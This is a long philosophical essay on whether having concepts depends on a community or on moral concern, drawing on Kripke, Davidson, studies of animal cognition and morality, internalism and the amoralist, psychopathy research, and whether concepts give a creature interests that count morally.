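It is hard to see why a community would help. The whole human race has done only a finite number of sums, and those sums fit strange rules as well as they fit addition. Kripke describes when people are entitled to say that somebody is following a rule, without claiming to find the missing fact in the community. But if we watched Crusoe from a boat for a year and his crosses met our tests, we would be entitled to say that he was marking the coves that the tide cuts off, and it would be odd to deny that he was doing so before we arrived.

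Wittgenstein's writings seem to support both sides. John Canfield suggests that they are consistent, because something can be essentially social and still have solitary exceptions. Chess is essentially a game for two, but people sometimes play against themselves. Language may well be similar. But a proof that every creature with concepts needs a community would fail if there were even one exception.

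Even if Kripke is right, the community he describes needs very little morality. Its members have to give mostly the same answers and notice when somebody gives a different one. Two bookkeepers who detest each other can do this all year. Ewin would say that they depend on a wider peace that keeps them from fighting. That is true of bookkeepers, but he has to argue for it from human needs and not from what following a rule involves.

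### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that two creatures were enough for having concepts, but that one was not. When a man sees a wolf and shouts, the causes of his shout include the wolf, the light that reaches him from it, and events in his eyes. If he shouts at another wolf next week, we say he has responded to the same kind of thing because we find the two wolves similar and the two shouts similar. Davidson thought the man's response could be about wolves only if another creature found these similarities too. Each creature responds to the wolf and to the other creature, and lines drawn from each of them to what they are both responding to would cross at the wolf.

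Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes this from another argument in which Davidson uses the triangle as an analogy. In *The Problem of Objectivity*, Davidson holds that all thought requires the concept of objective truth, because to believe something is to take it to be so when it might not be. He thinks only creatures that communicate with each other can have this concept, and concludes that "the possibility of thought comes with company". In one example, a learner points at a bird and asks what it is, and a teacher says it is a cormorant. The learner may need to point at several more birds before getting it right, and the teacher provides a test that doesn't depend on what the learner thinks.

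Neither argument clearly rules out a solitary thinker. Two people who admire a red sunset are responding both to the sun and to the dust that reddens its light, so comparing their responses does not single out one cause. And a single creature can sometimes make such a comparison alone. When Crusoe reaches into a pool for a fish, he finds it lower than it looked, and he locates it by using sight and touch together.

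Davidson could reply that a creature can adjust its aim without having the idea of a mistake. Herons presumably learn to strike below where a fish appears to be, perhaps without ever thinking that they were wrong about it. But Crusoe seems to have had this thought in his cove, when he expected to be trapped and then walked out dry. Davidson explains convincingly how a child could get the idea of error from adults. It is much harder to show that nobody could get it another way, and an experience like Crusoe's seems a promising way to get it.

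Davidson also sets a high standard for thought in general. He holds that nobody can think they see a snake without having many other beliefs about snakes, and that developed thought requires something like the ideas of "some" and "all". A set of teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, connects his view with Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects it tomorrow. By this standard, most animals would lack thoughts even if they lived with others. But Davidson admits that cases fall on a continuum and that there is little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. If so, a creature might fall well short of developed thought and still have concepts on the modest definition.

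### Whether shared values must be moral

Davidson makes a further claim that might involve morality more directly. He thinks we can interpret other people only if we assume that they are fairly rational and that most of their beliefs are true. *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020) explains that he applies a similar "principle of charity" to desires. In his view, we can understand people only if we find that they want many of the things we would want.

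Suppose a traveller who doesn't know the local language sees a woman touch a kettle, snatch her hand away and say a word. He guesses that the word means "hot". He is assuming that she noticed what he would notice about the kettle, and that she doesn't like being burned. If he thought she might enjoy it, he would have no more reason to guess "hot" than "lovely".

So the traveller and the woman must share some values, but this one is not moral. Davidson uses "evaluations" to cover wanting and cherishing things as well as thinking them right or obligatory. A pickpocket and his victim understand each other well enough because they both value the money. A torturer relies on the fact that he and his prisoner both think pain is bad to have.

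*Language and the Objectivity of Value*, a thesis, defends the claim that all thinking creatures share certain basic values, and then argues separately that ethical values are among them. The second argument adapts Tyler Burge's idea that rational creatures have a concept of agency, which allows them to take responsibility for some of their attitudes. But someone can take responsibility for his beliefs, for example by going back to check whether he locked the door, without taking any responsibility for how other people fare. The argument therefore has to show how the first kind of responsibility leads to the second.

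Moral values do matter when the traveller translates a moral word. He might hear people use a word when they scold one another and guess that it means "wrong". If he found that they applied it only to whistling before breakfast, and never to theft or cruelty, he would try another translation, such as "unlucky". So we can probably credit people with a word for "wrong" only if they share some of our moral judgements. It doesn't follow that everyone with a language has such a word, or that everyone who makes those judgements is motivated by them.

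### Representations without practices

If concepts are mental representations, as cognitive scientists usually suppose, it isn't obvious why having them would require a community. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and she combines these representations to form a third belief, that Dave is taller than Ben. A creature that had never met anyone could presumably make the same kind of inference about the heights of trees.

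Jerry Fodor, who called this system of representations a language of thought, tried to show that Wittgenstein's argument didn't apply to it and was a bad argument anyway. Fodor's opponents can still ask what gives the representations their content. If both flies and drifting seeds set off a certain representation in a toad's brain, we need a reason to say that it represents flies and that the toad is mistaken about the seeds. It might instead represent small moving things, in which case the toad has made no mistake.

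One possible reason is that flies feed the toad and seeds don't. That would connect representations with needs, much as Kovesi connected the concept of a table with the need for tables, but the need would belong to a single animal. This explanation is controversial because the toad might do just as well by representing small moving things, if most of them were flies. Comparing the toad with its neighbours wouldn't settle the matter either, since they snap at the seeds too.

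### Pigeons and photographs

Experiments on animals can show how much sorting a creature can do without a language. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons hundreds of colour slides. The pigeons could get food by pecking a key only when a slide had a person in it. The slides showed individuals, groups and parts of people, near and far away, in different postures and clothes. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) report that the birds learned quickly and also responded differently to new pictures with and without people.

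Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that the task was easy because the pigeons already had a concept of people and only had to apply it to photographs. Dittrich and Adam (2010) point out that birds may not see photographs as we do, since bird and mammal visual systems have evolved separately for some 310 million years. A pigeon might be sorting patches of colour and shape without seeing the photographs as pictures of anything.

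Pigeons could also do well by responding to visual similarity. People often classify things by more than how they look. If we hear that a vet has altered a dog to look exactly like a raccoon, most of us will say that it is still a dog. The 1964 experiment doesn't show whether a pigeon would make the same kind of distinction between a woman and a shop-window dummy. Herbranson (2017) points out that it isn't always clear what a successful animal has learned in such a task. Pigeons can also find tasks that seem simpler very hard. In another experiment, they failed to learn to sort drawings by whether a dot was inside or outside a closed curve, even after 49 sessions.

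A follower of Davidson has a different objection. When a pigeon pecks at a picture of an empty street, we say it has made a mistake because we know the experimenters were rewarding pictures of people. The pigeon simply gets no food. Perhaps its category is "pictures that bring food", and only the experimenters have the concept of a person in mind. In that case, the pigeon is like Kovesi's pupils, who could pick out taks on the blackboard but didn't know what taks were for. But the pupils could think they had got one wrong, and nothing in the experiment shows that a pigeon can think that.

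### Bees and sameness

Martin Giurfa and his colleagues tested honeybees on a task that is harder to explain by similarity to past examples. *Same difference* (Lee, 2001) describes the method. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and met a sample, such as a coloured card, at the entrance. It then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and the other with a different one, and got sugar solution only if it chose the match. The bees learned to match colours, and bees choosing at random would do as well in fewer than one in ten thousand such experiments (p < 0.0001). They could then match other kinds of stimuli without further training, and even transfer the rule from one sense to another. Other bees learned to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample.

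A pair of blue cards and a pair of striped ones are alike only in that each contains two of the same thing, so the bees could not have relied on a particular colour or pattern. A sceptic can say that they relied on familiarity. A bee that had just passed the sample might find the matching stimulus more familiar and have learned to fly towards whatever is familiar, or away from it under the opposite rule. It would then respond to sameness without thinking that two things were the same.

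In a recent review, Giurfa also credits bees with learning the relations of above and below, simple arithmetic and some understanding of zero. A sceptic can look for a way to explain each of these abilities without concepts, but needs more such explanations as the list grows. Concepts would be harder to explain away if a bee learned "same" and "above" in separate experiments and then, with no more training, picked out the thing that was both. That would suggest that its concepts could combine, as Sue's do, and so figure in thought.

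Bees and pigeons are social animals, unlike a Crusoe who has always lived alone. But no other bee taught these bees the rule or corrected them when they broke it. If they have the concept of sameness, it doesn't seem to depend on a shared practice of calling things the same, let alone on a sense of justice.

### Moral concern without moral concepts

Unlike bees, which may have concepts but no moral concern, some animals may have moral concern without having moral concepts. Rowlands (2012) begins *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* with two elephants. Eleanor, the matriarch of her family, collapses and cannot stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, lifts her to her feet and gently pushes her to make her walk. When Eleanor falls again, Grace cries out, tries to lift her, and stays beside her for an hour as it gets dark. If Grace were human, we would not hesitate to call this compassion.

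Philosophers usually distinguish moral patients, whose interests we ought to consider, from moral agents, who are responsible for what they do. Rowlands adds moral subjects, who are sometimes moved by moral considerations whether or not they are responsible. In an interview in IAI's *Animal Morality*, he mentions that medieval courts tried and executed animals, which he regards as silly. He thinks Grace could be a moral subject without being someone we could praise or blame. In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review of Rowlands's book on the subject, Pierce notes that he says rather little about actual animals. He argues only that nothing in the idea of moral motivation rules them out as moral subjects.

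Rowlands explains how an emotion can be moral using the example of Smith, who is indignant that Jones snubbed him. If Jones didn't see him, Smith has the facts wrong. If Jones did snub Smith but Smith deserved it, his indignation is still misplaced, because Jones did nothing wrong. So Smith's indignation is appropriate only if a moral claim is true, even if he never thinks of that claim. In the same way, Grace's distress might be appropriate only if Eleanor's suffering is bad, although Grace has no concept of badness.

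Monsó (2015), in *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, argues that an animal could be a moral subject even if it could not think about anyone's feelings. In her example, a dog, Higgins, sees his owner Jane crying on the sofa. Higgins can recognise distress behaviour, such as tears and a certain posture, and some reliable mechanism makes him upset about it. Being upset includes an urge to do something, so he comes over and puts his head in her lap. His reaction is appropriate only if Jane's distress is bad. Monsó thinks it would be misguided if Jane were only crying at the end of *Titanic*.

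Higgins may just want an unpleasant noise to stop. Other researchers have raised the same doubt about monkeys that refused to pull a chain for food when pulling it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Monsó replies that being upset by Jane's crying may be how Higgins is concerned for her, and that he goes to her when he could have run away. But if nuzzling Jane has usually stopped her crying, he might go to her to stop the noise. It would help to know what he does when the kitchen door is open and he can't hear her from there. If he is just as content in the kitchen, it is hard to believe he was concerned about Jane.

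*Animal Morality* (Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst, 2018) lists studies in which rats and pigeons helped others even when they gained nothing or lost something by it, and in which horses, elephants and prairie voles seemed to console companions in distress. Chimpanzees, dogs and rats also show signs of objecting to unequal treatment. These studies make moral concern in animals more plausible, but a sceptic can ask the same question about most of them that we asked about Higgins.

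Korsgaard would object to the claim even if Higgins stayed by the sofa all night. She locates morality in the ability to ask whether one ought to act as one feels inclined to. Without that ability, as Rowlands puts the objection, Grace is like a cork bobbing about on an ocean of motives. Rowlands explains why many philosophers agree by describing a man whose motives are hidden from him, so that he steps back from speeding buses without knowing why. The man has no control over his motives, so it makes no sense to say that he ought to resist them, and on the usual view they therefore can't be moral. Rowlands replies, as Monsó reports, that being able to examine a motive doesn't give anyone control over it. If he is right, people have no more control over their motives than Grace has over hers, so if ours can be moral, her lack of control is no reason to deny that hers are. Whether hers are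 moral still depends on what we think morality requires, and philosophers disagree about that as much as biologists do. *Questioning origins*, a 2025 paper on the evolution of morality, finds that some writers look for the crucial ability in helpful behaviour, others in emotions such as guilt, and others in practical reasoning. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, treats even moral agency as a matter of degree and separates it from responsibility.

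Some definitions of morals make the step from community to morality too easy. *One Biology and the Status of Humans*, from December 2025, proposes calling the brain concepts and abilities that keep a social group stable "morals". This resembles Ewin's idea that the moral point of view belongs to a species whose members have to get on together. But a group of fish might stay together because each fish avoids fights it would lose. If that is enough for morals, a creature can have them without caring about anybody else.

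Higgins cares about somebody else, if Monsó is right about him. What he cares about matters morally, but he doesn't know that it does, so that can't be why he cares. He therefore has moral concern only in an undemanding sense. He has no moral concepts, but he does have others. Monsó assumes that he can believe something like "this creature is displaying distress behaviour", which requires a concept of distress behaviour. The bee in the maze may also have concepts, but without any concern. Neither animal has the concept of murder, so neither case shows whether a creature could have that concept and not care.

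## Whether people without moral concern have moral concepts

Some people, unlike animals, might show us whether a creature could have the concept of murder without caring about murder. Suppose a hired killer sincerely says that what he does is murder and that murder is wrong, but he feels no reluctance before a job and no guilt after it.

Philosophers call a person without moral concern an amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the amoralist as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements while remaining utterly indifferent to them. Everyone agrees that people can seem to do this, but philosophers dispute whether an amoralist who says murder is wrong really judges that it is.

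### The case for the amoralist

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, describes a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you convince him that he morally ought to. He thanks you for settling the matter and says he is going home to bed, because he doesn't see why that gives him any motive to vote. Most of us would be baffled, and might doubt that he had really agreed.

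Externalists think the friend is unusual but possible. *amoralist challenge to internalism* (2005) quotes David Brink, who points out that if sympathy is a deep and widely shared trait, the vast majority of people will want to do what morality requires. Moral motivation could then be common and predictable without being necessary. Similarly, nearly everyone who discovers that the house is on fire wants to get out, but a person can have the concept of fire without wanting to.

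Brink's main argument is that internalism makes the amoralist inconceivable, although we seem to conceive of him easily. We can understand a hired killer who says that murder is wrong and asks why he should care. Hare's answer is that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, so the killer means only that other people call murder wrong.

That may be true of some killers. But suppose this one grew up in a valley where everybody considers feud killings honourable. He thinks about it and concludes that these killings are murders too, and that his neighbours have been wrong about them for generations, but he still takes the next job. When he calls the feud killings murders, he can't mean that people call them wrong, because nobody he knows does.

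Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, objects that externalists don't explain what such a belief amounts to, or how someone who believes that a thing is good but doesn't care about it at all differs from someone without the belief. In the killer's case we can point to some differences. He thinks his neighbours are inconsistent when they condemn a stranger for murder and drink to a cousin who did the same. If one of them gave a good argument that feud killings were self-defence, he would change his mind. The belief affects much of his thinking, though it doesn't affect his work.

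Bromwich quotes Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher who defends internalism, as writing that amoralists at best "try to make moral judgements but fail". Smith does not claim that they are reporting other people's opinions.

### A blind woman who uses colour words

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith uses a comparison with colour to explain how someone could lack a concept while sorting everything correctly. His example is a woman, blind from birth, who has a machine that lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. She calls tomatoes red and limes green as reliably as anyone, and she responds to the same property of the tomatoes as sighted people do. Some philosophers still deny that she has the concept of red, because they think having it requires being able to see things as red. Others think she has it. Both sides agree about how well she sorts things, so her reliability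 can't show which side is right.

Smith thinks the same is true of the killer. Externalists point out that he applies "murder" and "wrong" as well as anyone. But this shows that he has the concepts only if reliable use is enough for having them, and internalists deny that it is.

Externalists can also use the example of the blind woman. She can believe that her sister's coat is red, argue about it with a shop assistant, and later find out that her machine was faulty. It is hard to describe this without saying that she is thinking about red. Not knowing what red looks like may be a gap in her knowledge of red rather than a sign that she lacks the concept. Brink likewise holds that we can imagine someone who recognises certain demands as moral, and not just as what is conventionally called moral, but doesn't care about them.

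So the comparison helps Smith only if caring is related to wrongness as seeing is related to red. Most people tell red things from green ones by seeing them, but it isn't obvious that they tell murders from accidents by caring, since a coroner can often tell them apart from a wound and a bloodstain. Caring would be more like seeing if McDowell were right that people need some grasp of a community's concerns to judge new cases, and if they could get that grasp only by having similar concerns.

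It also matters when somebody went blind, since a painter who loses her sight at fifty keeps the concept of red. Several of the usual examples of amoralists resemble the painter. Bromwich describes a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to feed the baby regularly. Bromwich also discusses Richard Joyce's example of Eugenie, a character in the Marquis de Sade who has a careful moral upbringing before libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by the good and attracted to the wicked.

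The colour comparison suggests that both women still have moral concepts. Smith allows for depression, since he claims only that people's moral judgements motivate them if other things are equal, a condition he repeats in *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023). Eugenie isn't depressed, but she is drawn to acts because they are wicked, so she isn't indifferent either. The comparison gives the strongest reason to deny moral concepts to someone who has never cared about anything moral, just as the blind woman has never seen anything.

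Smith also argues from the way good people change their minds. Suppose a woman thinks she ought to keep a promise to meet a friend, and then decides that she ought to stay with a stranger who has collapsed. Her motivation normally shifts with her judgement. According to a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, Smith argues that externalists can explain this only by giving her a desire to do whatever is right, as such. He thinks this desire is close to a fetish, because a good person cares about the friend and the stranger themselves. The externalist Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that good people do have roughly this desire, and most of us would probably think no worse of the woman for having it. Even if Smith explains the woman's motives better than Svavarsdóttir does, his explanation need not apply to the killer, whose motives don't follow his judgements.

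Smith used to hold that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently from him must be wrong about the concepts they themselves used. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he no longer insists on this and allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. If it is, some people's concept of wrongness may involve motivation while other people's does not, and the killer could have the second kind.

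### Sofas and stars

Bromwich defends internalism by attacking the assumption that anyone who sorts things correctly must understand what they are. She borrows an example from Tyler Burge about a man she calls Albert. He picks out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe they are works of art or religious objects. He thinks most of them would collapse if somebody sat on them, and that many of our memories of sitting on them are delusions. Bromwich concludes that Albert can sort sofas without understanding what a sofa is. Kovesi would presumably agree, since Albert doesn't see what need sofas meet.

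The killer isn't much like Albert, because the killer can explain why people have the concept of murder. Bromwich accepts that amoralists needn't have strange theories, and uses Albert only to show that someone can sort cases correctly without understanding the concept.

However, Albert's case is a problem for the claim that the killer lacks the concept of murder. When Albert says that sofas are religious objects, we think he is wrong about sofas. If he had no concept of a sofa, he would have to be talking about something else, and he might even be right about it. So it seems a person can misunderstand a concept as badly as Albert does and still have it.

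Sawyer, in *Thinking about Morality*, takes a similar view of concepts in general. A child, an ancient Greek astronomer and a modern one believe different things about stars, but they share the concept of a star and grasp it to different degrees. Sawyer also thinks that moral beliefs essentially motivate people, so a lack of motivation can show that someone has not fully grasped a moral concept. On this view, the killer could have the concept of murder without fully grasping it. That would satisfy an internalist who wants to find fault with his understanding, but it would not show that people need moral concern to have moral concepts.

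Even if internalism were true, it might not show that people without moral concern lack moral concepts, because it is a claim about moral judgements. J. L. Mackie thought that moral talk presupposes objective values, that there are none, and that people who call things wrong are therefore always mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with talk about unicorns. A person needs the concept of a unicorn to deny that there are unicorns. Similarly, someone who agreed with Mackie could know exactly what people mean by "wrong", judge that nothing is wrong, and so have no moral judgements to motivate him. An internalist could say that to have the concept, he must be disposed to care if he ever changed his mind. But he might never change it, and so could have the concept of wrongness all his life without any moral concern.

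### A robot that feels nothing

The colour comparison also appears in the debate over whether a machine could be a moral agent. Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without feeling moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks these emotions to a blind person who can use the word "red" with the help of a device that detects light frequencies, but who cannot grasp, for instance, how colours are connected with moods. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. On Semler's account, having a concept is being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. A robot with no conscious experience could therefore have the concept of pain. It would know that those in pain want the pain to stop and that causing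 pain is bad, though not how pain feels. Ewin and Tapper would reject this because they hold that only conscious beings have concepts.

Semler's robot would not be an amoralist, though. Semler argues that it could want other people to be well off, and could help a stranger because helping was right. It would then have moral concern in the sense of treating moral considerations as reasons, even if it felt nothing. Semler also remarks that some existing AI systems can use moral concepts accurately, but does not commit to the view that they have those concepts. A system that learned moral words from human writing would have learned them from people who mostly care about morality, so its success would not be evidence about a society in which nobody did.

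### Psychopaths and playground rules

Psychopaths are the nearest thing to amoralists that researchers can test. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* lists their usual traits, including shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and remorse, manipulativeness and impulsivity.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave psychopaths a test that developmental psychologists had used with children. In each of the test's stories, a child either hurts somebody, for example by hitting them, or only breaks a rule, for example by talking in class. The experimenter asks whether the act was wrong, how bad it was and why, and whether it would have been all right if the teacher had allowed it. Even young children usually say that permission would make it all right to talk but not to hit.

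*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* explains that Blair's subjects were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. He compared ten who scored high on a psychopathy checklist with ten who did not. The psychopaths largely failed to distinguish the two kinds of story, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. They treated talking as seriously as hitting, and said that talking would be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

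This could mean that they saw no difference between harming people and breaking rules. But patients who hope for release have a reason to sound strict about everything, so a psychopath who knew the difference might have hidden it.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs. They told the prisoners that half the acts belonged in each group, which removed much of the motive to call every act a moral wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ.

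This study had more than five times as many subjects as Blair's and a better design. Its result overturns the general claim people drew from Blair's study, that psychopaths cannot tell moral wrongs from conventional ones, though it does not show that all psychopaths can. Aharoni and his colleagues conclude only that there are not enough data to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

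A more basic fault is that the test treats moral rules as serious, independent of authority, and based on the welfare of victims. Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that these features don't always go together. Pinching someone hurts, but it is probably less serious than parking across a freeway entrance at rush hour. Boxers can waive their right not to be punched, but it is still a moral right. Some religious people think all morality depends on God's authority, and nobody thinks they lack moral concepts. Levy's objection applies equally to Blair's study and the later one.

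### Runaway trains and stolen drugs

Most other studies use different tasks. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some, people said whether they would sacrifice one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train. In others, they judged which considerations mattered most in deciding whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

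Psychopathy had a correlation of only 0.14 with unusual answers and accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even this small link may be an overestimate. The analysis doesn't include Blair's task, and fewer than one in ten participants came from offender samples. It also counts a willingness to push the man as a sign of a moral deficit, but a convinced utilitarian might push him too, and would probably have thought harder about right and wrong than most people.

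Psychopathy is more clearly related to what people say they care about. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave 222 male offenders a questionnaire on how far they supported five kinds of moral value, and found that the more psychopathic ones gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. When Marshall and colleagues combined six studies that used this questionnaire, the correlation between psychopathy and concern about harm was −0.26. We can't compare the two correlations exactly, because they come from different tasks. But if psychopathy reduces concern more than it changes judgement, that is roughly what an externalist would expect.

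In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave 102 students a set of dilemmas and asked whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This resembles the hired killer, who makes ordinary moral judgements but does not act on them, though the students were only saying what they would do in hypothetical situations.

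Maaike Cima and her colleagues concluded in 2010 that psychopaths know right from wrong and simply don't care. Researchers still repeat this, for example in *When empathy leads to aggression* (2025). The original evidence was that psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people answered moral dilemmas similarly. Marshall and colleagues list the sample as 32 men, and a sample that small would probably reveal only a large difference between the groups.

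There are also signs that psychopathy affects what people know. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers judged whether an action was acceptable either to them or to society. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in their own standards and partly in what they think society's standards are.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports a more specific difference. High and low scorers agreed about physically hurting someone to achieve a goal, but high scorers judged threatening to injure someone no differently from acts that neither hurt nor frightened anybody. The researchers suggest that high scorers don't understand that fear is bad in itself. High scorers might instead understand this but think frightening people is acceptable anyway. If the researchers are right, however,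 a gap in feeling does go with a gap in what people count as wrong, which supports McDowell more than Brink.

### What correct answers leave open

A prisoner who takes one of these tests has already heard teachers, police officers, lawyers and probably a chaplain tell him what is wrong. He could distinguish hitting from talking in class by remembering what they said. The forced choice may make this easier, because it removes his reason to pretend and lets him report what other people think. Passing might therefore show only what Hare called an inverted-commas use of moral words, or a disengaged use like the anthropologist's. Passing would also not count against Ewin, who claims only that most people must have a sense of justice.

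Few of the subjects can have lacked all moral concern. Many of the studies that Marshall and colleagues combined measured psychopathic traits in students and other volunteers, and researchers still debate whether psychopathy is a matter of degree or a distinct category. Even a formal diagnosis doesn't guarantee that someone lacks moral concern. The checklist that most prison studies use has twenty items, each worth up to two points, and researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores at least thirty out of forty. Only four of the items are about a lack of remorse, shallow feelings, callousness and refusing to accept responsibility. A man could score nothing on those four and still reach thirty-two with full marks on the rest, which cover traits such as glibness, lying, impulsiveness and a varied criminal record.

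So internalists and externalists can both keep their views whether psychopaths pass or fail a test. An internalist can say that those who pass had enough moral concern to do so, and an externalist can blame failure on low intelligence, inattention or boredom.

### A harder test

A better study would choose subjects for a lifelong absence of guilt and sympathy, whatever they scored on the other items. It would also use cases that no memorized list covers, like the killer who hounds a man with a bad heart. The experimenters would need to check beforehand that people with ordinary moral concern mostly agree about these cases. They would also need to ask subjects for their reasons, since a yes or no could be a guess.

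They could also teach Kovesi's invented word "misticket" with two or three stories about bus conductors, then ask which mistakes in a hospital or a kitchen are of the same kind. As a control, they could teach the meteorologist's "tak" in the same way, explaining that its purpose is to predict the weather. Low intelligence alone could not explain why somebody extended "tak" easily but kept going wrong with "misticket". It would be worth including people who lost their moral concern late in life, perhaps after a brain injury. If the colour comparison is a good one, these people should do better than those who never had moral concern, just as the painter remembers red.

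It would also help to know whether the subjects can tell when everyone else is mistaken, as the anthropologist could when the aunts condemned the widow. A subject who has only learned what other people say should find this hard.

If people with no moral concern did well on all this, McDowell's followers could no longer claim that only those who share some of a community's concerns can judge its new cases. But Smith could accept the result, because the blind woman's machine also works on things nobody has ever seen. The killer may not care whether philosophers say he has the concept of murder. Like Enoch's shmagent, he could say he has the concept of "shmurder" instead, which covers exactly the same deaths, and keep using it to tell his neighbours that they are wrong about the feuds.

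## Whether having concepts gives a creature interests that count morally

Suppose the police catch the hired killer, and a guard wants to burn him with cigarettes for fun. Burning him would be wrong even though he has never cared what happened to anyone else. He has interests that other people ought to take into account, which is the second sense of "moral interests". Perhaps every creature with concepts has such interests, whether or not it cares about anyone.

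There is a tempting argument that it must:

1. Concepts serve purposes.
2. So a creature with concepts has purposes of its own.
3. Others can benefit or harm a creature that has purposes of its own, by helping or hindering them.
4. So it has interests, and others ought to take them into account.

If this argument worked, proving that honeybees have a concept of sameness would also prove that beekeepers owe something to each bee.

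### Whose purposes

Kovesi gives a reason to accept that concepts serve purposes, but someone can use a concept without sharing its purpose. An apprentice can read a tape measure without caring how long anything is. We know he has other purposes, such as getting paid, because he is human rather than because he can read a tape measure.

A guard bee can tell her nestmates from intruders. If a bear puts its nose into the hive, she stings it and dies, because her sting stays in its skin. It is hard to see how this ability serves a purpose of her own. It might serve the colony or the species, but the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, denies that a species can have interests. An individual elephant can have them, he thinks, but its species cannot because it has no beliefs or wants. He concludes that we owe the preservation of a species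 to future human beings and not to the species itself. If he is right, we could explain the guard bee's ability by how it helps honeybees survive, without finding anyone whose interests it serves.

The purposes may also belong to a thing's makers. Feinberg distinguishes two senses of "need". A car needs petrol in the sense that it won't run without it, but an empty tank isn't bad for the car. A hungry child needs a meal in the further sense that going without is bad for her, and only something with interests can have needs of this kind.

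Feinberg holds that trees, like cars, have no interests. When a gardener pinches off dead flowers before the seeds form, the bush flowers again and we say that it is flourishing, although she has frustrated its tendency to produce seed. He infers that our interest in the bush is what really flourishes. But a botanist can report that thistles are flourishing in a field that nobody uses. Feinberg treats such remarks as ironic or metaphorical, although the botanist seems to mean this one literally. Trees also grew towards the light long before there were people to want them to. Feinberg's better reason for denying that trees have interests is that they don't want anything.

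Some philosophers think that trees matter morally. Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, holds that living things in general have value in their own right. An oak presumably has no concepts, so if she is right, a thing can count morally without them. But the oak's value doesn't show that it has interests.

### Consciousness in the definition

In their afterword to Kovesi's book, Ewin and Tapper reserve concepts for conscious beings that can form purposes of their own, so by their definition anything with concepts has such purposes. A cash machine distinguishes one customer's number from another's, probably better than a bank clerk would, but it has no concepts in this sense because it isn't conscious and the purposes it serves are the bank's.

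On this definition, we can't establish that a creature has concepts until we have established that it is conscious and has purposes. A researcher who taught bees to match colours would have shown only that they could tell colours apart. To call that ability a concept, she would first have to know that the bees were conscious and had purposes, so she couldn't use the concept to prove either. She might as well argue directly from their consciousness and purposes that they have interests that count morally.

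Most of the conclusion is therefore already in the definition. That is not a fault, since Ewin and Tapper wanted to explain what concepts are, not to prove that we have duties to bees. The more modest definition, sorting that can be right or wrong and can be used in thought, doesn't mention consciousness or purposes, so finding that every creature with concepts has both would be a real discovery. Perhaps, for example, a creature would never think about anything unless it wanted something, but that needs a separate argument.

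### From purposes to harm

Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, describes a machine that looks for an electrical outlet when its batteries run low. If a desire is only a tendency to behave in a certain way, this machine wants to be recharged. Tooley thinks things without consciousness cannot have rights, so he explicitly limits rights to subjects of experiences.

Feinberg holds that a creature incapable of even rudimentary beliefs has no interests. He thinks interests are made up of desires and aims, and that desires require something like belief. A dog may want the thing in the bowl because it looks like food, or may go to the door because it expects a walk. Feinberg doesn't count a blind longing, with no idea of what is longed for, as a desire. This makes something close to concepts necessary for having interests, since the dog must be able to take some things for food and not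 others.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer bases interests on feeling rather than on having concepts. *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005) quotes his view that to have interests a being "must be capable of suffering or experiencing pleasure", which rules out giant sequoias and the Grand Canyon.

The being rooted in the riverbed shows how these views differ. Suppose it is conscious and wants to know which passing fish are eels, but has never felt pleasure, pain, boredom or disappointment. If I stir up the mud so that it can't see any fish for a day, Feinberg would apparently have to say that I have set back one of its interests, because I frustrated its aim. Singer would say that it has no interests to set back. It is hard to know who is right, partly because it is hard to imagine wanting something and feeling no disappointment at not getting it. But if Singer's answer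 is even reasonable, nobody has shown that concepts are enough for interests, even when the creature has purposes of its own.

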